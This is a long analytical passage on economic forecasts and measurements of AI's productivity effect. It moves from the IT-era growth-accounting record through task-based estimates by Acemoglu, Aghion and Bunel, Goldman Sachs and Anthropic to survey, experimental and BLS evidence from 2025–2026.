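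Economists were also slow to recognise the boom once it had begun. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, wrote that the economy's strength continued to "astonish economic forecasters". The official productivity data available to Oliner and Sichel in early 2000 ended in 1997, so they extended the figures themselves. Highfill and Samuels count about 13 years between Solow's remark and a consensus that IT was contributing significantly to growth. Demand for IT fell sharply soon afterwards.

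Oliner and Sichel (2002), in *Information Technology and Productivity*, projected that output per hour would grow 2 to 2¾ per cent a year over roughly the next decade. For the low end of the range, they assumed that progress in chipmaking would slow from its pace during the boom to its historical average, and for the high end, that it would slow halfway to that average. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2002), in *Projecting Productivity Growth*, used a similar approach and projected 2.21 per cent.

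Output per hour in American business grew by a little over 2 per cent a year on average in the decade to 2011, close to both projections. But it grew very fast until 2004 and much more slowly afterwards, and neither projection included this slowdown.

Later projections used more data but were less accurate. In *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?*, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh used figures up to 2003 and raised their ten-year projection of productivity growth to 2.6 per cent a year. They kept that projection in *The Sources of the Second Surge of U.S. Productivity* (2006), expecting growth to slow from its 2000–04 pace, but only to about the 1995–2000 rate. Growth in the decade after 2005 was roughly 1.5 per cent a year. In 2008, after growth had visibly slowed, Jorgenson and colleagues still projected about 2.4 per cent.

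The accounts contained one possible warning of this second turn, though it is much easier to see in hindsight. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) describes a sharp pullback in IT investment after 2000, and Jorgenson and colleagues found that other factors mattered more than IT in 2000–04. But overall productivity was growing faster than in the late 1990s, so it was reasonable to think that economic growth no longer depended on IT.

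By 2013 the question was whether the boost from IT had ended, which Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) examined in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* Crafts and Woltjer report that IT added 1.50 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1995–2004 but only 0.64 in 2004–12, which was less than in the years of Solow's paradox. The Cato Institute reports that John Fernald and Jorgenson, each working with colleagues, both found that productivity growth had slowed before the recession of 2007–09, so the financial crisis was not the original cause of the wider slowdown.

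Forecasters then lowered their projections. Fernald (2016) projected that American GDP would grow 1½ to 1¾ per cent a year over the next seven to ten years, below the traditional rule of thumb of about 2¾ per cent. Actual growth from 2016 to 2024 was about 2.5 per cent a year. Growth accountants had overestimated growth after a boom and underestimated it after a slump, each time by about one percentage point a year.

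## Forecasts of AI's productivity effect built from tasks

Growth accountants projecting the effect of computers in 2002 had decades of data on prices and investment. Generative AI had almost no such record when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so economists turned to experiments on individual tasks. They estimate the share of the economy's work that AI could do or speed up, and multiply it by how much cheaper that work would become. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, call this "task accounting".

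The result is a social saving calculated in advance. Take a task that costs P₀ today and will cost P₁ with AI, and that people now do Q₀ times a year. The forecast gain is the fraction of the cost that AI saves, multiplied by the task's share of GDP:

Gain/GDP = (P₀ − P₁)/P₀ × P₀Q₀/GDP = (P₀ − P₁) × Q₀/GDP

The forecast uses today's quantity, so unlike Fogel's figure, it is a lower bound on the gain from the tasks it covers. The gap between the forecast and the true gain is small when costs fall slightly, but it grows as they fall further. If the elasticity of demand is 1, the true gain is 8 per cent larger than the forecast when the cost falls by a seventh, and twice as large when the cost falls by four-fifths.

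### Acemoglu's calculation

In the best-known of these forecasts, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated how much AI would raise American TFP over ten years by multiplying four numbers.

The first is the share of work that AI could affect. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had asked the AI model GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a database of what workers in each American occupation do. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI, together with software developers might build on it, could affect more than half of its activities. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks make up 20 per cent of American work.

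Firms will not use AI for an exposed task if it costs more than it saves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that computer vision, software that interprets images, was worth using in 23 per cent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applied their figure to every kind of AI. Since exposed tasks make up 20 per cent of the economy, this leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy where AI would be worth using.

Acemoglu put the saving in labour costs at 27 per cent, the average of the results of two experiments. Professionals completed short writing tasks 40 per cent faster with ChatGPT, and customer service staff resolved queries about 14 per cent faster with an AI assistant. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers finished a task 55.8 per cent faster, because the task suited the AI tool unusually well.

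Finally, labour is only part of what a task costs. In the industries that do the exposed tasks, its share is 53.5 per cent, so saving 27 per cent of labour costs reduces total costs by 14.4 per cent. The whole chain is:

TFP gain = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

AI would therefore raise TFP by 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier draft used a labour share of 0.57, which gave 0.71 per cent, and some summaries still quote that figure.

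Acemoglu then reduced the estimate, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task, such as boiling an egg or writing a standard piece of code, success is observable and follows from simple rules. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on many details and there may be no reliable record of which past diagnoses were right. In hard tasks, an AI system must learn by copying people, and will tend to perform like the average person. Acemoglu classed 27 per cent of exposed work as hard and assumed a labour saving of 7 per cent for it, half of the customer service figure. This lowered the estimated TFP gain to 0.53 per cent.

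GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more. If capital grows in line with output, GDP is 0.93 to 1.16 per cent higher after ten years. With a large investment boom, it is 1.4 to 1.56 per cent higher.

### The same chain with other inputs

Goldman Sachs had published a much larger forecast in March 2023. According to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the bank's economists thought AI could replace up to a quarter of current work and raise productivity by 15 per cent over about ten years. A labour saving of 60 per cent on a quarter of all work would give the same 15 per cent, though they did not use Acemoglu's formula. Multiplying the 15 per cent by Acemoglu's labour share converts it into a TFP gain of 8 per cent. Goldman Sachs's ten years start only once businesses have widely adopted AI, so its economists and Acemoglu disagree partly about when the gains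 will begin.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but replaced three of his inputs. They put exposure at 60 per cent, using a study based on the abilities jobs require instead of their tasks. They raised the profitable part to 50 per cent because computing had been getting about 22 per cent cheaper each year. For the labour saving they used 40 per cent, the average of all three experiments. They also used a later result for customer service staff, who were about 25 per cent more productive after three months with the assistant. The formula then gives a productivity gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years. With other published inputs, their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

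*Estimating productivity gains*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, estimated time savings from actual use of its model, Claude. The researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, AI cut the time by about 80 per cent on average. The researchers assumed that the whole American economy would adopt such systems within ten years, that AI would not improve, and that tasks missing from the sample would see no gain. They calculated that AI would then add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or 1.08 points to TFP growth.

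The important difference between Anthropic's formula and Acemoglu's is that Anthropic's uses logarithms, so a task that becomes five times as fast counts as a gain of ln 5, or 1.61, instead of a saving of 0.8. This is right if the elasticity of demand for the task is 1, and it doubles the forecast. For a saving of 27 per cent, the two versions differ by only a sixth. Anthropic's total implies that the tasks in its sample cover about 11 per cent of American wages.

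In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations and allowed for Claude's failures. Multiplying each task's saving by its success rate reduced the gain in labour productivity from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year. For businesses that use Claude through their own software, the gain fell to 1.0.

The table puts these forecasts into the same units. An asterisk marks an input that does not come directly from the forecasters. The labour share for Goldman Sachs is taken from Acemoglu, and the other marked inputs are calculated from the forecasters' published results. Anthropic gives labour's share as 0.64, but its results of 1.8 and 1.08 points imply 0.60, so the table uses 0.60.

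| Forecast | Work exposed | Part AI does profitably | Labour saving | Labour's share | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Acemoglu, with hard tasks | 20% | 23% | 22%* | 0.535 | 0.53% | 0.05 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Goldman Sachs | 25% | 100%* | 60%* | 0.535* | 8.0% | 0.80 |
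| Anthropic, November 2025 | 11%* | 100% | 80% (counted as 161%) | 0.60* | 10.8% | 1.08 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 11%* | 67%* | 80% (counted as 161%) | 0.60* | 7.2% | 0.72 |

The forecasts differ mainly because the forecasters expect AI to take on different shares of the economy's work. This share is the product of the first two inputs. Acemoglu expects 4.6 per cent, Goldman Sachs 25 per cent, and Aghion and Bunel 30 per cent. Anthropic is the exception, because its researchers count only 11 per cent of work and their result is higher than Acemoglu's mostly because they assume a larger saving on each task. With Acemoglu's saving of 27 per cent, Anthropic's first forecast would fall from 10.8 to 2.1 per cent. Labour's share makes little difference because it ranges only from 0.535 to 0.65, the figure in *AI Economics* (2026).

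Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent may be too high for this formula, because it is the share of jobs exposed to AI, and a job can be exposed while most of its tasks are not. Goldman Sachs's economists found that about two-thirds of jobs were exposed to some degree, but that AI could replace only a quarter of the work. If Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent likewise corresponds to about 25 per cent of work, their forecast falls from 0.68 to 0.29 percentage points a year.

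The low forecasts agree partly because they share an input. Cunningham's summaries show that IMF economists and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also used the 23 per cent figure from Svanberg's study of computer vision. The IMF economists forecast 0.2 points a year for Europe, and Penn Wharton forecasts about 0.15 for the United States. If the 23 per cent figure is wrong, all of these forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

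### Which inputs 2026 has overtaken

The 23 per cent figure was the weakest input. Acemoglu acknowledged that extending it from computer vision to all AI was "not an innocuous step", but had no other source. Aghion and Bunel point out that it also reflects the cost of AI at the time of the study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. In Svanberg's scenarios, the figure rises to about 50 per cent within ten years if costs fall by 22 per cent a year, and to about 80 per cent if they halve every year. Acemoglu replied that firms pay for data and programming as well as computing. He therefore treated even a 10 per cent annual fall in costs as fast, and calculated that it would raise the TFP gain to about 0.9 per cent.

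Acemoglu's investment estimate also fits badly with the 23 per cent. He assumed a modest rise in capital partly because generative AI does not seem to require huge investments by the firms that use it. But if AI is cheap to use, it is hard to see why it would be unprofitable for three-quarters of the tasks it could help with. The cost of checking its work might be part of the reason.

Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20 per cent now looks low too. By November 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 per cent of occupations, up from 36 per cent in Anthropic's earlier data. This shows only that some people in those occupations had tried it, but Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people were using Claude for a wider range of purposes, and that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often.

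How much work counts as exposed also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. In the January calculation, Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, and it chose that threshold to reproduce the earlier result of 1.8 points. Counting tasks that appeared as few as 15 times would have raised the gain to about 5 points a year, a bigger change than the allowance for failures makes. If the average saving stayed the same, the tasks would cover about 31 per cent of wages instead of 11.

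The evidence on labour savings is more mixed. The experiments behind Acemoglu's 27 per cent used ChatGPT-3.5 and other early systems, on writing tasks that took people 20 to 30 minutes. By late 2025, businesses using Claude through their own software succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person three and a half hours. In software tests by the research group METR, one Claude model reached the same success rate on two-hour tasks, and its successor did so on tasks of about five hours. But Anthropic's 80 per cent comes from Claude's own estimates of task times, not from measurement, and Claude could not see the work people did afterwards to check and correct its answers. In a test on 1,000 real software tasks, its estimates tracked the actual times slightly less well than the developers' own estimates did. Controlled experiments found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 per cent,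 and in some cases AI slowed people down. Most of those experiments tested older models, so the saving in 2026 is probably more than 27 per cent, though probably less than 80 per cent.

Acemoglu's view of hard tasks holds up better on how much time AI saves than on what AI can do. He listed "diagnose" among the verbs that mark a task as hard. Anthropic found that Claude had high success rates at interpreting diagnostic images, the core of a radiologist's job. But in its November study, Anthropic estimated a time saving of only 20 per cent for checking such images, perhaps because experts already do it quickly.

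Acemoglu's forecast triples if 50 per cent of exposed tasks are profitable to automate and the labour saving is 40 per cent. The TFP gain is then 2.1 per cent over ten years, which is still only about 0.2 percentage points a year.

### When a task's weight changes

All these forecasts rely on Hulten's theorem, which is exact only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out the next term in the approximation. If λ is an industry's Domar weight, A is its productivity and Y is total output, then

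Δlog Y ≈ λ × Δlog A + ½ × (dλ/dlog A) × (Δlog A)²

The first term is Hulten's. The second accounts for the change in the industry's weight as its productivity rises, and adding it is roughly the same as using the average of the weights before and after. Its sign depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which people change the ratio in which they use two things when their relative cost changes by one per cent. Hulten's theorem overstates a large gain if the elasticity is below 1, because spending moves away from whatever gets cheaper, and understates it if the elasticity is above 1, because spending moves towards whatever gets cheaper.

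A hypothetical firm inspects houses with 100 equally paid workers, of whom 20 write reports and 80 visit the houses. AI then makes report-writing five times as fast. Hulten's theorem, in logarithms, multiplies report-writing's weight of 0.2 by the log of 5, 1.61, to give a log rise in output of 0.32, or 38 per cent. But a report is of little use without a visit, so the elasticity of substitution between the two should be low. If it is 0.5, the firm moves ten of its writers to visits, and the weight of report-writing falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Using the average weight of 15 per cent gives a rise in output of about 27 per cent, close to the exact answer of 26 per cent.

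In a second imaginary firm, 20 workers write answers to customers' questions and 80 answer the same questions by telephone. Customers don't much mind which they get, so suppose the elasticity is 1.5. When AI makes writing five times as fast, the firm moves 16 people from the telephones to writing. The weight of writing rises from 20 to 36 per cent, and output rises by 56 per cent. The exact figures come from

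Y₁/Y₀ = (λA^(σ−1) + 1 − λ)^(1/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity and A is 5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers on the faster task afterwards | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 20 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 36 | 56% |
| 2 | 56 | 80% |

Anthropic ran the same test on its own forecast in January 2026, varying how easily workers can substitute one task for another within an occupation (the elasticity of substitution). Before allowing for failures, the forecast gain in labour productivity was 1.8 percentage points a year at an elasticity of 1, 0.7 to 0.9 points at 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 points at 1.5. Allowing for failures lowered the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 to between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

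The lower elasticity is probably more realistic for the economy as a whole. Acemoglu uses 0.5 for tasks. Baqaee and Farhi cite evidence that industries mostly complement one another, although firms within an industry are closer substitutes. They calculate that the growing weight of industries with slow productivity growth, known as the Baumol effect, reduced American TFP growth by a total of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) allow for this effect in a task-based forecast covering 65 American industries, and still find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

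The second-order term hardly matters for Acemoglu's own forecast. With a weight of 4.6 per cent and a cost saving of 14.4 per cent, an elasticity of 0.5 changes the gain by about one twenty-fifth. His forecast is small because his inputs are small, and the first-order approximation is good enough for inputs of that size.

No inputs to Acemoglu's formula could have produced a forecast of transformative AI. Suppose AI could do all human work at no cost, so that the first three numbers in the chain were 100 per cent. The TFP gain would equal labour's share, or 57 per cent for the whole economy. With Acemoglu's allowance for investment, GDP would double over ten years, growing by about 7 per cent a year. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires at least 20 per cent a year. People who cite Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent as evidence against transformative AI are therefore relying on his inputs,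 above all his estimate that AI will take on 4.6 per cent of work. Acemoglu wrote that he could not completely rule out revolutionary effects and that his article did not address them.

The exact formula has no such ceiling, but at an elasticity below 1 the result depends on the work AI cannot do. At an elasticity of 0.5, an AI that did 20 per cent of work infinitely fast would raise output by only 56 per cent, and one that did 90 per cent would raise it a hundredfold. Forecasting whether AI will be transformative therefore requires knowing how much work will be left for people, which the experiments behind these forecasts do not measure.

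### What the chain leaves out

The chain values only savings on tasks that people already do, so it leaves out new tasks and new ways of organising work. A forecaster who applied it to electric motors in 1900 would have missed the gains from redesigning factories. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could matter more than savings on old ones. He leaves them out because they are hard to measure, because he thinks the industry is focused on automation and on making money from personal data, and because good new tasks may require new institutions. Asked himself where the new tasks would come from, in an interview for MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he answered, "I don't think we know those yet". That is a fair reason not to estimate their effect, but it doesn't imply that the effect will be zero.

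**New goods.** A product that nobody sells yet has no share of GDP, so a task-based forecast gives it no value. A forecast made this way in 1800 would have given no value to railways.

Savings on existing tasks raise productivity once, and growth then returns to its old rate. Aghion and Bunel argue that AI which helps people find new ideas could raise the growth rate permanently, but they do not estimate by how much. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek guessed that faster innovation would add one percentage point a year to growth, on top of an 18 per cent gain from more productive workers. In Cunningham's summary, this nearly doubles output over twenty years, compared with a rise of 33 per cent in their baseline. Bontadini and colleagues treat AI as a better way of producing software, research and other intangible capital, and find that it could add up to one percentage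 point a year to American labour productivity growth.

Acemoglu excluded such effects because he thought large advances in science through AI were unlikely within ten years. In a 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that this made Acemoglu "the prisoner of his own assumptions". Cowen argued that Acemoglu's article would be misleading, even if literally correct, if many of the gains arrived in years 10 to 15. The objection is especially strong for anyone using the forecast as a warning, because research done within the ten years could cause growth to surge just afterward.

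**AI that improves during the forecast.** Three of the four inputs depend on what AI can do and what it costs, and both will change before the ten years are over. Anthropic assumed AI would stay at its 2025 level and said its result might therefore be an approximate lower bound. Acemoglu used exposure ratings that allow for some future software, but his estimates of savings come from two studies published in 2023. A forecaster can use larger numbers in the calculation, but needs a separate forecast of AI's abilities to get them.

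Acemoglu's main defence is that other omissions make his estimate too high. Firms are slow to adopt new technology, and fewer than 1.5 per cent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. Many exposed tasks are in small and medium-sized firms, which he expects to change slowly. Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit, as in the J-curve, and he cites an estimate that digital technology takes at least twenty years to get past the curve's flat part. He therefore regards 0.66 per cent as an upper bound.

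The histories of computers and steam both support his point about delay, but AI starts from a larger base. Bontadini and colleagues note that making and delivering software already accounts for about 4 per cent of GDP in some economies. By their account, steam engines reached that share only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared. AI also reaches many users through computers and software they already have, whereas a mill owner had to buy and install an engine.

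He also argues that some of the new tasks will be harmful, such as making deepfakes, manipulative advertising and cyberattacks. To estimate the harm, he used a study in which students valued a month of Instagram or TikTok at $53 on average, but would also have paid $19 to have everyone they knew, themselves included, leave the platform. From this he estimated a loss of 36 cents for every dollar of revenue. If AI expanded social media, digital advertising and spending on cyberattacks and defences by 2 per cent of GDP, people would be worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 per cent of GDP. Acemoglu calls the estimate very speculative, and he counts all advertising on Google's search engine as harmful. The harmful tasks would still raise measured GDP, so the estimate is not a reason to expect slow growth.

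## The savings from AI already in use

Acemoglu and the other forecasters had to guess how much work people would do with AI, but economists can now ask the people who use it how much they do.

### Hours saved at work

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming track how much working time generative AI saves in the United States. Every quarter they ask employed adults who used it for their job in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. They count non-users' savings as zero. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the savings rose from 1.41 to 2.17 per cent of all hours worked.

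This figure depends on how many hours people work with AI and how much time they save in those hours. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 per cent of workers used AI for work in a given week by the second quarter of 2026, and 6.3 per cent of all working hours involved it. Without AI, the work done in those 6.3 hours of every 100 would have taken 2.17 hours longer, or 8.47 hours in total, so AI cut the time by 26 per cent.

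That is very close to the 27 per cent Acemoglu assumed. But he expected AI to take on only 4.6 per cent of work within ten years, and its share of working hours had passed that level by mid-2025. The two shares are not quite comparable, since an hour with AI can include work that it barely helps with. Still, if workers had spent all the saved time on equally useful work, TFP would already be about 1.2 per cent higher (2.17 per cent times a labour share of 0.57), nearly twice his forecast for the whole decade. Either the forecast was too low or much of the saved time does not lead to more output.

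The survey question explains a little of the gap. People answer it for the work they do now, including some they would have skipped without AI. Fogel's formula has the same bias. If the elasticity of demand is 1, correcting for it lowers the savings from 2.17 to about 1.9 per cent of hours.

Other estimates are similar. Cunningham put the gain from AI in 2024 at about 0.5 per cent of output, while Bick and colleagues' figure for late 2024, multiplied by labour's share, gives 0.8 per cent. In February 2026, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated that AI had added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to American productivity growth over the previous year. The article reports a 1.6-point rise in the share of working hours involving AI and cites a review of real-world studies that found average productivity gains of 15 to 30 per cent.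 Multiplying these figures gives roughly the same range. The magazine called its estimate "almost certainly too generous", because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to productive use.

### What people would accept to give AI up

People also use AI outside work, often for free, and a survey of working hours misses that benefit. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024. They compared this with the roughly $7 billion that four leading AI companies earned from generative AI in the United States (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025).

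In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next day, in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access, which was $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying by 115.3 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, which is roughly 0.6 per cent of GDP.

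This method avoids two of the social saving's problems. It measures consumer surplus directly, so it needs no correction for elastic demand. The researcher also does not have to choose the counterfactual, since each person can consider what they would do without AI.

However, much of the total comes from a small number of people. Half of the users in March 2026 would have given up AI for $11.48 or less, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the surplus would be only $16 billion. But 12 per cent refused even $500. Counting each of them at $500 adds $60 to the average of $124.50, so almost half of the $172 billion comes from people whose true valuation is unknown. Some of them may depend on AI for their living and need thousands of dollars to give it up. Others may have refused because the question was hypothetical and they weren't turning down real money.

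Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also point out that people might want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, and their answers probably include some of the time they save there, so adding the consumer surplus to the value of hours saved would count part of the gain twice.

The answers would be more reliable if researchers took AI away from some of the people who accept the money. METR (2026) suggested this after asking technical workers a similar question. The median participant said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but METR considers this weak evidence.

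### The social saving of one AI task

Suppose a translator charges $50 to translate a short report, and an AI system does it equally well for 50 cents. Firms now buy a million AI translations a year, for $500,000. The social saving is $49.50 per translation, or $49.5 million a year.

With an elasticity of demand of 1, firms would have bought only 10,000 translations at $50 each. The correction derived for Fogel's railroads gives a true gain of $500,000 × ln 100, or $2.3 million, so the social saving overstates the gain by a factor of about 21. Firms save $495,000 on the 10,000 translations they would have bought at $50. The other 990,000 are worth, on average, $1.83 more than they cost.

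Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, apply the same reasoning to working time. They show that the time AI saves on the tasks people used to do is a lower bound on the gain, and the time it saves on the tasks they do now is an upper bound. The bounds are furthest apart for what they call "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One author began building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would previously have taken months, but he had built almost none before then, which suggests that they were not worth much to him.

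METR (2026) raises a related objection to Anthropic's forecast, which applied an 80 per cent time saving to whole categories of work. People may use Claude mainly for the parts of each category where it helps most. A translator might save 80 per cent of the time on the passages given to Claude and much less on the rest.

The result also depends on what firms would have used instead of AI. The $50 translator is the most expensive alternative. Ordinary translation software, with some editing, might cost $10. The figures in Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imply that the price of AI of a given quality falls to about a ninth each year, so the same translation might have cost $4.50 with last year's AI model. The table keeps the million translations at 50 cents each and the elasticity of 1.

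| Alternative | Cost per translation | Social saving | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | $50 | $49.5 million | $2.3 million | 21 times |
| Ordinary software | $10 | $9.5 million | $1.5 million | 6 times |
| Last year's AI model | $4.50 | $4.0 million | $1.1 million | 4 times |

If the alternative is last year's model instead of a translator, the social saving falls by a factor of 12, but the true gain falls only by about half. An analyst who skips the elasticity correction can therefore get almost any answer by choosing a suitable alternative.

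Comparing AI with the cheapest thing firms could have used without it, which may well be software, measures what AI is worth in total. A comparison with last year's model measures only what a year of progress added.

If a firm would have left the report untranslated, there is no old price to use. The gain is what the translation is worth to the firm, minus 50 cents.

The new price should include the cost of making the result usable. If someone has to spend $8 worth of time checking each translation, the full cost of the AI version is $8.50. With total spending still at $500,000, the true gain compared with a translator falls from $2.3 million to $0.9 million.

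### Does saved time become output?

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 programmers list tasks on software projects they knew well, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, but it increased the time by 19 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed that it had made them faster.

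METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. This time AI shortened tasks by 18 per cent for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for 47 new ones, though both results could be due to chance. METR (2026) thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers now refuse to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. This problem will get worse as AI improves, and researchers may soon find it hard to observe skilled programmers working without AI. Fogel faced a similar difficulty, and had to estimate what wagons would have cost in 1890 because railroads had replaced them.

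Even an accurate figure for time saved can overstate the value of what people produce. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Cadillac tasks would produce this pattern. The respondents were not a representative sample, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

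When researchers set the tasks and pay for results, the gains can be large. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI raised the earnings of consultants, data analysts and managers from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute, including bonuses. Most of the gain came from simpler tasks. On "agentic" tasks, the increase was only 34 cents a minute and could have been due to chance.

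Companies' own records avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they show how much was produced, not what it was worth. The usual unit in software is the merged pull request, a change to the code that has passed review. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and estimated that those who adopted AI coding agents merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. These engineers already had older AI tools, so the gain over having no AI at all could be larger.

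*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company nearly reached it in the tenth month. Engineers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept rising as they gained experience, to about one and a half times its earlier level. The extra changes were larger than before, so engineers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

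But the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Review became the bottleneck, like the house visits in the previous section's example. He and his colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later had to reverse or repair. *Vibe Coding* (2026), however, cites records from 22,000 programmers at many companies, in which individual gains persisted but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the gains.

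Outside software, workers may keep some of the saved time for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8 per cent of their working time, but the time a worker saved was almost uncorrelated (0.008) with the change in that worker's output. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time for leisure on the job.

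The correlation alone can't establish this, because one worker might use AI to finish the same work sooner while another uses it to produce more in the same hours. Both would be more productive, but time saved and extra output would not rise together. Errors in people's answers would also weaken any correlation. But if Suh and Oh are right, AI has made these workers better off in a way GDP does not record, and it could raise output later if employers ask for more work.

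### What a yearly series would add

A series of estimates can be informative even when each one is biased. If people overstate their time savings by the same proportion every year, the estimated growth rate is still correct.

A series of estimates can also show how much of a rise in savings comes from wider use and how much from better tools. In late 2024, about 4.1 per cent of American working hours involved AI, and the time saved was 1.41 per cent of all working hours, or 21 minutes for each hour worked with AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the saving per hour worked with AI was still 21 minutes. The whole increase in total savings came from people using AI more, although the models had improved greatly. One possible reason the saving per hour did not rise is that new users were less skilled than the early ones. Another is that people had moved on to harder tasks.

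AI use has plenty of room to keep growing. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that for 40 per cent of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but for most of those tasks fewer than half do.

The Stanford figures for consumers show a similar split. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value per user rose by 27 per cent and the number of users by 17 per cent. From March to July 2026, the value per user fell slightly, and the total rose only because the number of users grew. New users who valued AI less than existing users did could have lowered the average, even if nobody came to value it less.

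Yearly comparisons also reduce the error from elastic demand. Suppose the price of a translation had fallen from $50 to 50 cents over ten years, by the same percentage each year, while firms kept spending $500,000 a year. Comparing each year with the one before and adding up the ten social savings gives $2.9 million, which is 27 per cent more than the true gain of $2.3 million. A single comparison between the start and end of the decade would give 21 times the true gain. If prices fall to a ninth of their previous level every year, yearly comparisons still give almost four times the true gain, but quarterly ones would overstate it by only a third. As with steam, though, adding up stages can undervalue early improvements.

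Growth in the series has so far been far below the level that would indicate transformative AI. The time saved at work rose by 0.36 per cent of hours in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Even if all of that increase became output, it would have to be more than fifty times as large each year to add 20 percentage points to growth.

But both surveys could miss such a jump because they cap the answers. The highest answer in Bick and colleagues' survey is "more than 4" hours a week, so someone who saves five hours gives the same answer as someone who saves thirty. If the researchers counted that answer as five hours, the measured savings could never exceed an eighth of a 40-hour week, even if AI did nearly everyone's work. The consumer survey stops at $500 a month, and 12 per cent of users have already reached that limit.

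## AI in United States productivity statistics, 2025–2026

If AI does more of the economy's work, output per hour should rise, regardless of what workers report in surveys. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes this measure, called labour productivity, every quarter for businesses outside farming. The latest figure, for the third quarter of 2026, is growth at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). This is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Productivity in that quarter was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

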